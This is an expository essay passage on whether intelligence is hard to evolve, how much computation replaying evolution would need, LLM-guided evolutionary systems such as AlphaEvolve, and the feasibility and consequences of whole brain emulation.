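SIA instead strongly favours easy evolution, because the easy universe contains about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Even if biologists had evidence that made the hard universe a trillion trillion times as probable, someone who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that we don't live in it. But SIA favours easy evolution only up to a point. If intelligence always evolved quickly, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, and aliens might have settled Earth before humans appeared.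 Even so, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under SIA, there is almost no probability that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve.

Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to SIA, but using it to settle a question about biology is strange, because almost no biological finding could change the answer. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us should become certain that we live in one. The rest of the evidence matters mainly to people who reject SIA.

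### Intelligence in other animals

Intelligence had to evolve in our ancestors for humans to exist, but it did not have to evolve in any other lineage. The selection effect therefore cannot explain cases of convergent evolution, where similar abilities evolved independently in other lineages.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless have large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl, probes it repeatedly, retreats to its den, then returns and pulls out the cork. Crows and ravens, whose lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and one crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. Elephants, which separated from our lineage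 about 100 million years ago, use tools and recognise themselves in mirrors.

These cases make it unlikely that complex learning, memory and tool use were a major barrier once nervous systems existed. In slides on the same subject, Shulman leaves three explanations open. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a worm-like ancestor. The last step, from a chimpanzee, crow or octopus to a human, may be the hard part. Or the worm-like ancestor may, by great luck, already have had a brain that was easy to extend.

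The third possibility is difficult to exclude. Nervous systems evolved only once, and a shared ancestor can pass on hidden advantages. Eyes evolved in many lineages, for example, but all of them use opsins, light-sensitive proteins already present in the common ancestor. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that could never scale up to human level, just as a chess program cannot easily grow into a general intelligence. The absence of a second human-level species is weak evidence that the last stretch is difficult, because the first such species may prevent others from evolving. Humans have driven many species to extinction and occupy the niche of dominant tool user.

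### The timing of evolution

The other evidence is how long evolution took. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter found that the time intelligence needed to evolve on Earth is surprisingly close to the time Earth stays habitable. Current estimates are about 4.6 billion years for the first and 5.6 billion for the second.

Carter argued that if intelligence normally evolved much faster than it did on Earth, we should have appeared when the Earth was much younger. If it normally took about as long as a planet stays habitable, this would be an odd coincidence, because he saw no connection between the pace of evolution and the lifetime of a star. He therefore concluded that it normally takes far longer, so most planets stop being habitable before intelligence evolves, and on the few where it does evolve, it would tend to appear late. This counts against the view that intelligence evolves easily,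 so the timing evidence does not all favour machine intelligence.

Carter attributed the difficulty to a few "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the time available. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates the consequences with an example about picking locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about successful attempts. In those attempts, a lock that normally takes ten hours and a lock that normally takes a million years take about the same time to open, since otherwise the attempt would have failed. The time left over is also about as long as the typical time between opening one hard lock and the next.

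The chance of completing n hard steps in a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. So among the planets that succeed within 5.6 billion years, the share that finish within 4.6 billion is (4.6/5.6)ⁿ, and the average time left over is 5.6/(n + 1) billion years:

| Hard steps (n) | Average time left over | Share finishing as early as Earth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.8 billion years | 82% |
| 5 | 0.9 billion years | 37% |
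| 10 | 0.5 billion years | 14% |
| 20 | 0.3 billion years | 2% |
| 100 | 0.06 billion years | 3 in a billion |

Earth's history fits a model with five hard steps much better than one with a hundred, so luck cannot have sped up evolution continuously for billions of years. The model also implies that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

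The model limits only the number of hard steps, which weakens the evolutionary argument because a single step could be hard enough to make intelligence almost impossibly rare. Shulman and Bostrom also describe a problem that the timing would not reveal. If most planets quickly evolve a nervous system that can never support high intelligence, and animals with it fill the available niches, better designs may never evolve.

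### Were there any hard steps?

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) question whether Carter's model is needed. They examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, and they are spaced fairly evenly through Earth's history, as the model predicts.

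But an event can look unique without being improbable, because other examples may have died out and left no evidence. Biologists long thought that a complex cell had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent photosynthetic organelle, until they recognised that an amoeba had done much the same around 100 million years ago. We know of only three photosynthetic species in its group, and if they had lived and died a billion years earlier, we would probably not know about them. The first success may also prevent later ones, by taking the available food and space or by changing the environment.

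Mills and colleagues attribute humans' late appearance to conditions on Earth. People need at least half of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere has reliably provided that for only about the last 9 percent of Earth's history. Humans could therefore have appeared late even if they were likely to evolve once conditions allowed it. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they propose testing the two explanations by looking for signs of oxygen and technology on other planets.

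If they are right, Carter's timing argument gives little reason to doubt that machine intelligence can be built. The two-billion-year wait for oxygen has no bearing on how hard it is to find a design for a mind, and computer programs do not need oxygen. Even if the rise of oxygen was lucky, that would make humans rare without making AI harder to build.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, take a different view of hard steps and propose two: the genetic code and symbolic language. A code is useless without something to interpret it, but in living cells the code also contains the instructions for building the interpreter, so both had to emerge together. They argue that language posed a similar problem. Their conjecture is so far supported by theory. If it is right, intelligent life is less likely to evolve elsewhere, but the two steps would be less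 of an obstacle to engineers, who do not need a genetic code and can give machines the language that people already have.

### What the argument is still good for

Trained systems now match people on many tasks, which is more direct evidence that machine intelligence is feasible than anything in the fossil record. Engineers built these systems without first settling the question of hard steps in evolution.

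The success of these systems suggests that workable designs are not extremely rare. It does not show that evolution is an easy way to produce intelligence, because many of the systems learned from text that people wrote. They therefore started with the results of human evolution and culture, which a population of programs evolving from nothing would not have.

The second premise therefore still matters for the evolutionary route. If intelligence arises on one living planet in a thousand, repeating the whole process would take about a thousand attempts on average, and at one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ no computer would be enough. But engineers could start with simulated nervous systems and skip any unlikely steps that came before them, including the origin of life and of complex cells. The animal evidence suggests that the odds of getting from there to the level of a crow or an octopus are reasonable. There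 may still be a hard step between that level and ours, and we cannot tell from the timing evidence how hard it was.

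## How long would it take to evolve intelligence on computers?

If evolution can produce human-level intelligence without extraordinary luck, a fast enough computer could in principle repeat the process. This route is attractive because programmers would only have to set up variation and selection, without understanding how intelligence works. When it would succeed depends on how much computation it needs and how soon computers can supply it.

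### One cycle of an evolutionary algorithm

The biologist Richard Dawkins gave a toy example in his book *The Blind Watchmaker*, which *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* describes. A program starts with 28 random characters and has to reach METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL, a line from *Hamlet*. Each cycle has four steps:

1. Copy the current phrase many times.
2. Change a few characters in the copies at random (mutation).
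3. Score each copy by how closely it matches the target.
4. Keep the best copy and start the next cycle with it.

Each character can be a letter or a space, so there are about 10⁴⁰ possible phrases, and finding the right one by typing at random would take far longer than the age of the universe. Dawkins's program needed 43 cycles, which at a hundred copies per cycle means scoring only 4,300 phrases.

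Selection works so well here because every extra correct letter raises the score, comparing two phrases takes almost no computation, and the program contains the correct phrase from the start. Anyone trying to evolve a mind has no finished mind to compare the candidates with, and has to let each one develop, learn and act before scoring it.

Scoring therefore takes far more computation than any other step. If a very simple model spends 1,000 FLOPS on each neuron, simulating twenty years in the life of a brain with 10¹¹ neurons, roughly the human number, takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Copying a genome of three billion letters with a few random errors takes perhaps 10¹⁰ operations, so scoring takes trillions of times as much computation as mutation.

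### The cost of replaying evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to simulate all the nervous systems that evolution had to work with. They leave out everything before the first nervous systems, since computers run on electricity and engineers need not reinvent the chemistry of cells. The estimate multiplies three numbers:

- Neurons alive at any one time: about 10²⁵. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and giving each of them as many neurons as a fruit fly (10⁵) makes 10²⁴. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover other animals. Humans hardly matter, since before farming they had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.
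- Speed-up: 10⁹, to replay a billion years in one. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old.
- FLOPS per neuron: 1 to 10¹⁰. A very simple model needs about 1,000 and an electrically realistic one 1.2 million. The most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more again, while models that treat neurons in groups may need as little as 1 per neuron.

The required speed is therefore

10²⁵ × 10⁹ × (1 to 10¹⁰) = 10³⁴ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS

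Shulman and Bostrom report a range of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. The upper ends agree, but 10³¹ looks like a mistake, because it would mean a neuron needs only one operation every 17 minutes. Their own assumptions support 10³⁴. Completing the whole replay in a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, would take between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. Some forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, use a total of this kind as an upper bound on the computation AI could require.

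In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom used Japan's K computer, which ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS, for comparison. It fell 18 to 28 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) short of the computing power needed to evolve intelligence. They estimated that ordinary computers improve by one order of magnitude every 6.7 years, which would close the gap sometime between about 2133 and 2200.

The outlook has hardly changed since. The fastest scientific supercomputers now run at around 10¹⁸ FLOPS, two orders of magnitude more than in 2012, which is roughly the increase expected at that growth rate. The remaining 16 to 26 orders would take 107 to 174 years at the same rate, or 80 to 130 years at one order every five years. Clusters of AI chips are faster if less precise arithmetic is enough. A million chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second would reach 10²¹, which would shorten these estimates by 15 to 20 years.

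Building more of today's computers cannot close a gap this large. Current AI chips perform roughly 10¹² operations per joule, so running at 10³⁴ FLOPS would take 10²² watts, more than 50,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Most of the gain would have to come from more efficient chips or a more efficient search.

In 2014, the roboticist Alan Winfield separately estimated the energy needed to evolve human-equivalent AI. According to Robohub, his estimate was about 100,000 exajoules, roughly what humanity would use in 200 years at the 2010 rate. This includes a factor of a million for population sizes, generations, species and failed runs, a factor he considered very optimistic. With today's chips, even the least demanding version of Shulman and Bostrom's replay would take about three million times as much energy.

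*Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (Yampolskiy, 2018) cites a much earlier date, about 2080, from the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. Mahoney counted the copying of DNA and the making of RNA and proteins, and arrived at 10⁵⁰ operations over three billion years. He assumed that the world's computers performed 10²⁰ operations per second and would become ten times faster every five years. His total for evolution averages about 10³³ operations per second, and computers would reach that speed around 2080. They would then only match the speed of life on Earth, so replaying evolution would take another three billion years. To finish within one year, they would have to be faster by another nine or ten orders of magnitude, which on the same assumptions moves the date to the late 2120s.

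### What could bring the date forward

Natural selection was a very wasteful way to produce intelligence. It favoured intelligence only when the benefits outweighed drawbacks such as higher energy use and slower growth. In dangerous surroundings, animals died before they could benefit from learning. Much of the selection acted on unrelated traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. The same lethal mutations kept recurring, and species could get stuck with designs that no small change would improve.

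Shulman and Bostrom think a programmer could avoid much of this waste by selecting for intelligence alone, using gradually harder tests. Scoring a candidate might also take far less computation than simulating its brain for a lifetime. A smaller population might be enough too, since many of the 10²⁵ neurons belong to animals, such as insects, that are not among our ancestors. But Shulman and Bostrom found no basis for estimating the total savings, which they said "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". The table shows when a computer could finish the replay in one year, starting from 10¹⁸ FLOPS in 2026.

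| Savings (orders of magnitude) | 10³⁴ FLOPS, tenfold growth every 6.7 years | 10³⁴ FLOPS, every 5 years | 10⁴⁴ FLOPS, every 6.7 years | 10⁴⁴ FLOPS, every 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2133 | 2106 | 2200 | 2156 |
| 5 | 2100 | 2081 | 2167 | 2131 |
| 10 | 2066 | 2056 | 2133 | 2106 |
| 25 | already possible | already possible | 2033 | 2031 |

The calculation cannot give a date, because the result depends much more on the savings than on the growth rate, and nobody knows how large the savings are. It can, however, rule out some combinations of assumptions. With the neuron model that needs the least computation and savings of 25 orders of magnitude, replaying evolution would take 10⁹ FLOPS, which is less than a phone provides. Researchers have run evolutionary algorithms on far faster machines for decades without producing anything like a mind, so they have not found savings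 on that scale.

Other requirements push the date back. The estimate covers nervous systems but no bodies or surroundings, and a physically realistic virtual world could take far more computation to simulate than the brains in it. Robots could evolve in the real world, but evolution would then run in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom think important steps might take millions of years. Needing a thousand attempts instead of one would add another 20 years at the slower growth rate.

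### What people have managed to evolve

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, reviewed the literature up to 2018 and concluded that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch. One system, AI Programmer, took 5,700 generations to write a program that printed "hi" along with some stray characters. A program that printed "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations. A review that Yampolskiy cites found that evolved programs contained at most two nested loops.

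The field had some successes with narrower problems. John Koza, one of its pioneers, got two patentable inventions from a 28.8-day run on a machine with a thousand nodes. Yampolskiy thinks most such progress came from larger computers searching more of the possibilities, much as a random search would.

He blames the failures mainly on the nature of software. Working programs are rare among all possible programs, and a small change usually breaks one instead of making it slightly better, so programs don't improve steadily, as the attempts at Dawkins's phrase did. Candidates are also hard to score, because nobody has a formula for how good an operating system is, and having human users judge every candidate would be far too slow.

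These experiments used a tiny fraction of the computation in Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, so they do not show that a full replay of evolution would fail. Nervous systems may also be easier to evolve than code, because slightly strengthening one connection usually changes behaviour only slightly. But the experiments suggest that it is hard to find ways to greatly reduce the computation needed.

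### Should the search aim at intelligence?

Selecting directly for intelligence may not speed up evolution, though it seems the most obvious shortcut. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, uses the computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman's example of trying to breed intelligence by giving bacteria IQ tests. Every bacterium fails, so the scores do not show which to keep, and the tests would remain useless until something as clever as a child had evolved.

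Selecting for a higher score can also favor the wrong steps. Rewarding engineers for devices that heat food a little faster would not have led to the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. Shulman and Bostrom's gradually harder tests would help with the bacteria only if somebody knew which early abilities lead to intelligence.

Clune proposes an AI-generating algorithm instead, an automated process that starts out simple and learns how to produce general AI. It has three parts:

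- It searches for good architectures, meaning the ways in which a neural network's parts connect.
- It searches for good learning algorithms, so that the systems it produces become better at learning.
- It generates the environments in which those systems learn, in an order that suits what they can already do.

The third part had received the least research, and Clune thought it was probably the hardest. A program can become very good at Go by playing against itself, but it will never learn to drive or write poetry that way, because its world contains only Go. In an open-ended search, new challenges would keep appearing, as they did on Earth. Clune and colleagues had taken a first step toward this with POET, an algorithm that creates new environments along with the agents that learn in them.

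Clune notes that an AI-generating algorithm can use learning methods other than evolution for its outer search, and these could need much less computation than replaying evolution. He doesn't estimate how much they would need, however, and how to keep what made evolution work while using far less computation remains an open question. He calls AI-generating algorithms the only approach we can be certain works, because it produced us. That is true of evolution on Earth, but because of the selection effect, our existence cannot show how often such a process succeeds.

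In 2019 Clune thought this path somewhat more likely to reach general AI first than the usual one, in which researchers invent the components and fit them together. He was very uncertain about this, and he expected hand-designed systems to be more useful in the near term, as they have been so far. Today's leading language models have largely hand-designed architectures and learned much of what they know from text that people wrote, so developers had a rich source of training material without needing an algorithm to generate it.

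### Letting a language model propose the changes

Newer evolutionary systems use language models to make the mutations. The best known is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced. The mathematician Terence Tao and three co-authors describe how it works in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) adds some details:

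1. A person describes the problem, supplies a starting program and provides an evaluator, which is code that scores candidates.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model reads the prompt and proposes a change.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it. The best correct programs join the population, which AlphaEvolve also keeps varied so that the search doesn't settle on one idea too early.

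This partly solves the problem with software that Yampolskiy described. Random changes usually break a program, but a language model trained on a great deal of human code proposes changes that a programmer might try. The evaluator then catches the mistakes the model still makes.

According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about three quarters of the time and beat it about a fifth of the time.

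The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which Clune helped develop, applies the same idea to a coding agent, which is a language model combined with code that lets it use tools. The agent rewrites that code, tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to an archive from which later versions can branch. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The language model stayed the same, so the entire gain came from better tools and ways of working.

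Other researchers soon built open-source systems modeled on AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and *CodeEvolve* (2025). DeepEvolve (*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, 2025) adds a research step before each change, because a shortage of good ideas can limit the search in broader scientific fields.

### Evolution or design?

These systems are evolutionary in form, with a population, variation and selection, but it is less clear how much the evolution contributes. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. One method asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best at the end. It did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other showed the model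 a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, whatever their scores, and did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on six.

Selection in every generation therefore added little on most of these problems. One large exception was the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve's published result was 593 and both simple methods stopped at 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from selection.

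How people set up the problem mattered more. On another of the nine problems, where lower is better, every method improved the previous record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large. ShinkaEvolve matched its best published result for packing circles into a square in all three runs with expert hints, but in only one of three without them. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

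Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*. In a typical run, about 30 percent of the lines the language model added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in 118 runs. The most common change was adjusting numerical settings, but changes to a program's structure were more likely to raise its score.

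Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs on mathematical problems and adjusted their settings with an ordinary optimisation method, using 24 evaluations for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, the result was at least as good as the best program from the full run. Most of what the later stages of evolution achieved could therefore have been done with much less computation.

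These systems are best described as a mixture of evolution and design. People choose the goal and the search space, a model trained on human work supplies most of the ideas, and selection keeps the ones that pass the test. Selection is still needed to tell good proposals from bad ones, but the process is very different from blind evolution that starts with nothing.

### Does the loop close?

An evolutionary algorithm normally improves its candidates without improving itself. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), Yampolskiy classes this as weak self-improvement, in which large early gains soon give way to small ones. In recursive self-improvement, as he defines it, each version would also be better at making the next. Even then the gains can shrink, as in his example of a program that speeds up other programs. Applied to its own code,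 it might gain 20 percent the first time, 3 percent the second, and nothing after a few more rounds.

Within a single run, AlphaEvolve is closer to the weak kind. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts it with TTT-Discover, a system that retrains its language model on the problem during the search. AlphaEvolve's model does not change, so it is no more capable at the thousandth mutation than at the first, although it has better programs to start from.

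AlphaEvolve creates a feedback loop across runs by speeding up the training of Google's Gemini models, which it uses itself. Google Cloud reports that it made an important piece of Gemini's code 23 percent faster, which cut training time by 1 percent. It also recovered 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity through better scheduling. VentureBeat adds that it simplified a circuit for Google's AI chips, and that chip designers checked the change before adopting it. By May 2026, according to Feedbagel's *AlphaEvolve*, the system had become a regular part of Google's infrastructure and had found improvements in two days that used to take people months.

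The loop exists, but it is weak in the one place where Google gives a figure for it. If every new model shortened the next one's training by 1 percent, halving the training time would take 69 rounds, or about 17 years at three months per round. Shorter training also does not by itself make a model better at proposing mutations. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a more direct loop, since a better coding agent can be better at rewriting its own code, but the agent cannot improve beyond what its fixed language model can do.

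Evolving a mind from simple nervous systems is infeasible now and will probably remain so until late this century or well beyond, unless somebody finds a way to do it with far less computation. Evolution guided by language models is already useful because it skips most of that work. But it depends on models that developers have already designed and trained, so it could speed up that route to machine intelligence but would not provide an alternative if training stalled.

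## How long would it take to copy a human brain, and what would follow?

Copying a human brain would avoid evolution's long search for a working mind, but somebody would have to measure the brain in extraordinary detail. Chalmers uses a short argument to show that this would lead to human-level AI:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate this machine, there will be human-level AI.

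The main opponents of step 1 are dualists who think that a nonphysical mind helps steer the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose rejected step 2, arguing that no computer could reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that the machine doesn't have to be an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers could build devices that rely on them too. Searle's objection to step 3, that an emulation might understand nothing, doesn't apply if intelligence is defined by behaviour.

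The words "before long" are harder to defend. Chalmers argues that computers can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, but this shows only that emulation is possible in principle. How soon it could happen depends on how much of the brain's detail an emulation must reproduce.

### What an emulation needs

In their roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to match the results. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

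Making an emulation takes three steps:

1. Scanning: technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope.
2. Interpretation: software traces every neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses (the junctions between neurons) and estimates how each part behaves. People correct its mistakes.
3. Simulation: a computer updates the state of all these parts from moment to moment, and exchanges signals with a simulated body and environment.

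Researchers also need recordings from living brains, both to set the model's parameters and to check its behaviour.

According to Sandberg and Bostrom, researchers could copy a brain without understanding how the whole brain produces intelligence. They would need a database of its parts and connections, and the local rules by which each part changes. But the plan assumes that detail below some scale makes no difference to what happens above it. This is true of lasers, whose output physicists can predict without following every atom, but not of turbulent fluids. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect.

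Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap lists eleven levels of detail. For some of them, the table shows how much memory a copy of a human brain would need and when they expected that much memory to cost a million dollars.

| Level of detail | Memory (terabytes) | Expected year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons that fire, and their connections | 8,000 | 2019 |
| Also voltages and ion channels in each part of a cell | 10,000 | 2019 |
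| Also concentrations of small molecules | 1 million | 2029 |
| Also proteins and gene activity | 10 million | 2034 |
| Every molecule separately | 310 trillion | 2069 |

Most workshop participants thought one of the first three levels in the table would be enough, though two suspected that early emulations might need details of how proteins combine. The roadmap's estimates of the processing power needed ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOPS. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that computing power per dollar would grow tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years, so those 15 orders of magnitude would take 56 to 96 years. Uncertainty about biology therefore affects the date much more than uncertainty about computers.

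Computers have since passed the lower end of that range. El Capitan, one of the fastest supercomputers, performs about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS. But it has 5,400 terabytes of main memory, less than the roadmap projected a million dollars would buy by 2019, though this memory is a fast and expensive kind. Zanichelli and colleagues find that El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of a leading machine from 2004 but only 540 times the memory. They now consider memory and the links between chips the main hardware bottlenecks for brains the size of a mouse's or larger.

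### From worms to humans

A connectome is a complete wiring diagram of a nervous system. As of late 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues describe the state of the field as follows:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring diagram | What simulations reproduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | Complete, for about ten individuals | Crawling and simple responses to the senses |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
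| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | Some eye and swimming movements |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain, only partly corrected | Activity in patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain, mostly uncorrected | Some large-scale activity, with estimated wiring |

Work on the worm C. elegans shows that a wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain. Biologists published the worm's first wiring diagram in 1986, after 15 years of work, but no one has yet emulated the animal faithfully. In one experiment, researchers activated the worm's neurons with light and measured how signals spread between more than 23,000 pairs of them. The signals often took different routes from those the wiring suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Researchers have still not recorded more than about half of the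 worm's neurons at once.

The fruit fly is the most encouraging case. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the connectome of an adult fly to build a model with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse, until stimulating sugar-sensing neurons produced the right response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. Of the model's 164 predictions that were tested by experiment, 91 percent were right. This is a striking result for such a simple model, but the predictions mostly concerned two well-studied circuits. The model's neurons are silent unless something stimulates them, and it leaves out most of the chemistry that changes a fly's mood and alertness.

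The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, which is only 2 to 3 percent of the brain. Recording neurons' activity is even harder, because light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can resolve individual cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. Researchers would therefore have to infer how most neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably.

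Human brains add a problem of scale. The largest sample mapped in detail is about one cubic millimetre, and at its first release people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Researchers have nevertheless simulated a network of 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,012 graphics chips. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They estimated its connections from brain scans that cannot show individual neurons, so the network does not reproduce any person's actual wiring. The simulation shows that computers can handle a network of roughly the right size, but it provides very little evidence about whether a copied brain would think.

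### Costs and dates

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. The mouse figure is consistent with a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* reports that estimate as $200–300 million for imaging plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing.

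Better software could remove most of the second cost. A summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the human figure to $86 billion. According to the summary, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within a decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, while an attempt to emulate a mouse would cost a billion dollars or more. For humans, it describes an international project costing at least $10 billion, in "about a decade or more", but gives no date for success. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

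A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates what it would take to scan a human brain. Twenty electron microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is 2,400 times as large, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost something like $100 billion. Another method swells the tissue in a gel so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. With this method, a human scan might take 16,000 microscope-years and cost around $4 billion if researchers could combine the best sample preparation with the fastest optics, which nobody has yet done at the required resolution.

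Copying the brain's ability to learn would take more than money. Biologists understand fairly well how signals pass between neurons in milliseconds, but they know much less about the chemical processes that strengthen and weaken synapses over hours and form new ones over days. Researchers can't easily watch these changes, because the methods that show individual synapses destroy the tissue. Most existing models therefore keep the connections fixed. According to the memo, a copy made this way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form lasting memories. It could hardly do research, so it would not be enough for an intelligence explosion.

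### Why success might not lead to an explosion

Even if researchers solve all these problems and a copied brain learns and works as well as the original, more accurate copying would not make it more intelligent. This route is attractive because researchers might copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, but for the same reason they could succeed and still not know how to improve it.

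The first emulations would also need a lot of hardware. The memo estimates that running one at normal human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a widely used type of AI chip, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At 20,000 chips each, the world's entire supply of AI chips at the end of 2026, by the memo's forecast, could run about 2,000 emulations. One percent of that supply could run 20, which is too few to transform science, however talented the emulated researchers were.

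### How emulations might still bring one

Chalmers still expects emulations to speed up the search for an extendible method, through faster hardware, large numbers of copies and editing. A single scan could supply any number of copies, so a laboratory could have a thousand copies of its best scientist without training a thousand people. Editing is the only one of the three that could raise intelligence directly. Researchers could change an emulation in ways that would be impossible or unethical with a living brain, then restore a saved version if the change did harm.

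In 2008, Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman discussed how quickly this would happen, as part of a debate that Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later published as a book. Hanson expected emulations to make the economy grow far faster, but not to put one project in control. He thought many groups would join the race once success looked affordable, and he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader's main task would then be to make emulations cheaper. Hanson thought the first large savings would come easily and later ones would be much harder to find.

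Shulman replied that a lead of this size could matter a great deal, because the leading project could delay selling emulations and instead copy its best researchers and have the copies improve the software. Each efficiency gain would let the same computers run more researchers, who could look for further gains.

On the memo's figures, if the first savings cut the computing needed per emulation a hundredfold, the chips that ran 20 emulations would run 2,000. That could be a decisive advantage over a rival a year behind. But a brain model has a limited amount of waste to remove, and if Hanson is right that savings soon become hard to find, this loop would slow down on its own. To keep it going, the emulations would have to find ways to improve minds as well as reduce the computing they need.

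They also disagreed about how well copies would work together. In a 2010 paper, Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could devote itself to a single project more completely than any company. Hanson was more sceptical because he thinks large-scale coordination is very hard.

### Does anyone still expect emulation to come first?

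In 2008 there was a reasonable case that brain emulation would come before AI. Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that emulation had a well-defined goal and seemed achievable by extending existing technology, while nobody could measure how far away AI was. They also noted that AI might come first. Shulman thought emulation would probably not come first, but wrote about what would follow if it did.

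The memo predicts that AI will reach human level within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, and reports that practically everyone who has considered the matter expects emulation to take longer. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. Spending on the scale of today's AI industry could make emulation arrive sooner, but there is no sign of such spending.

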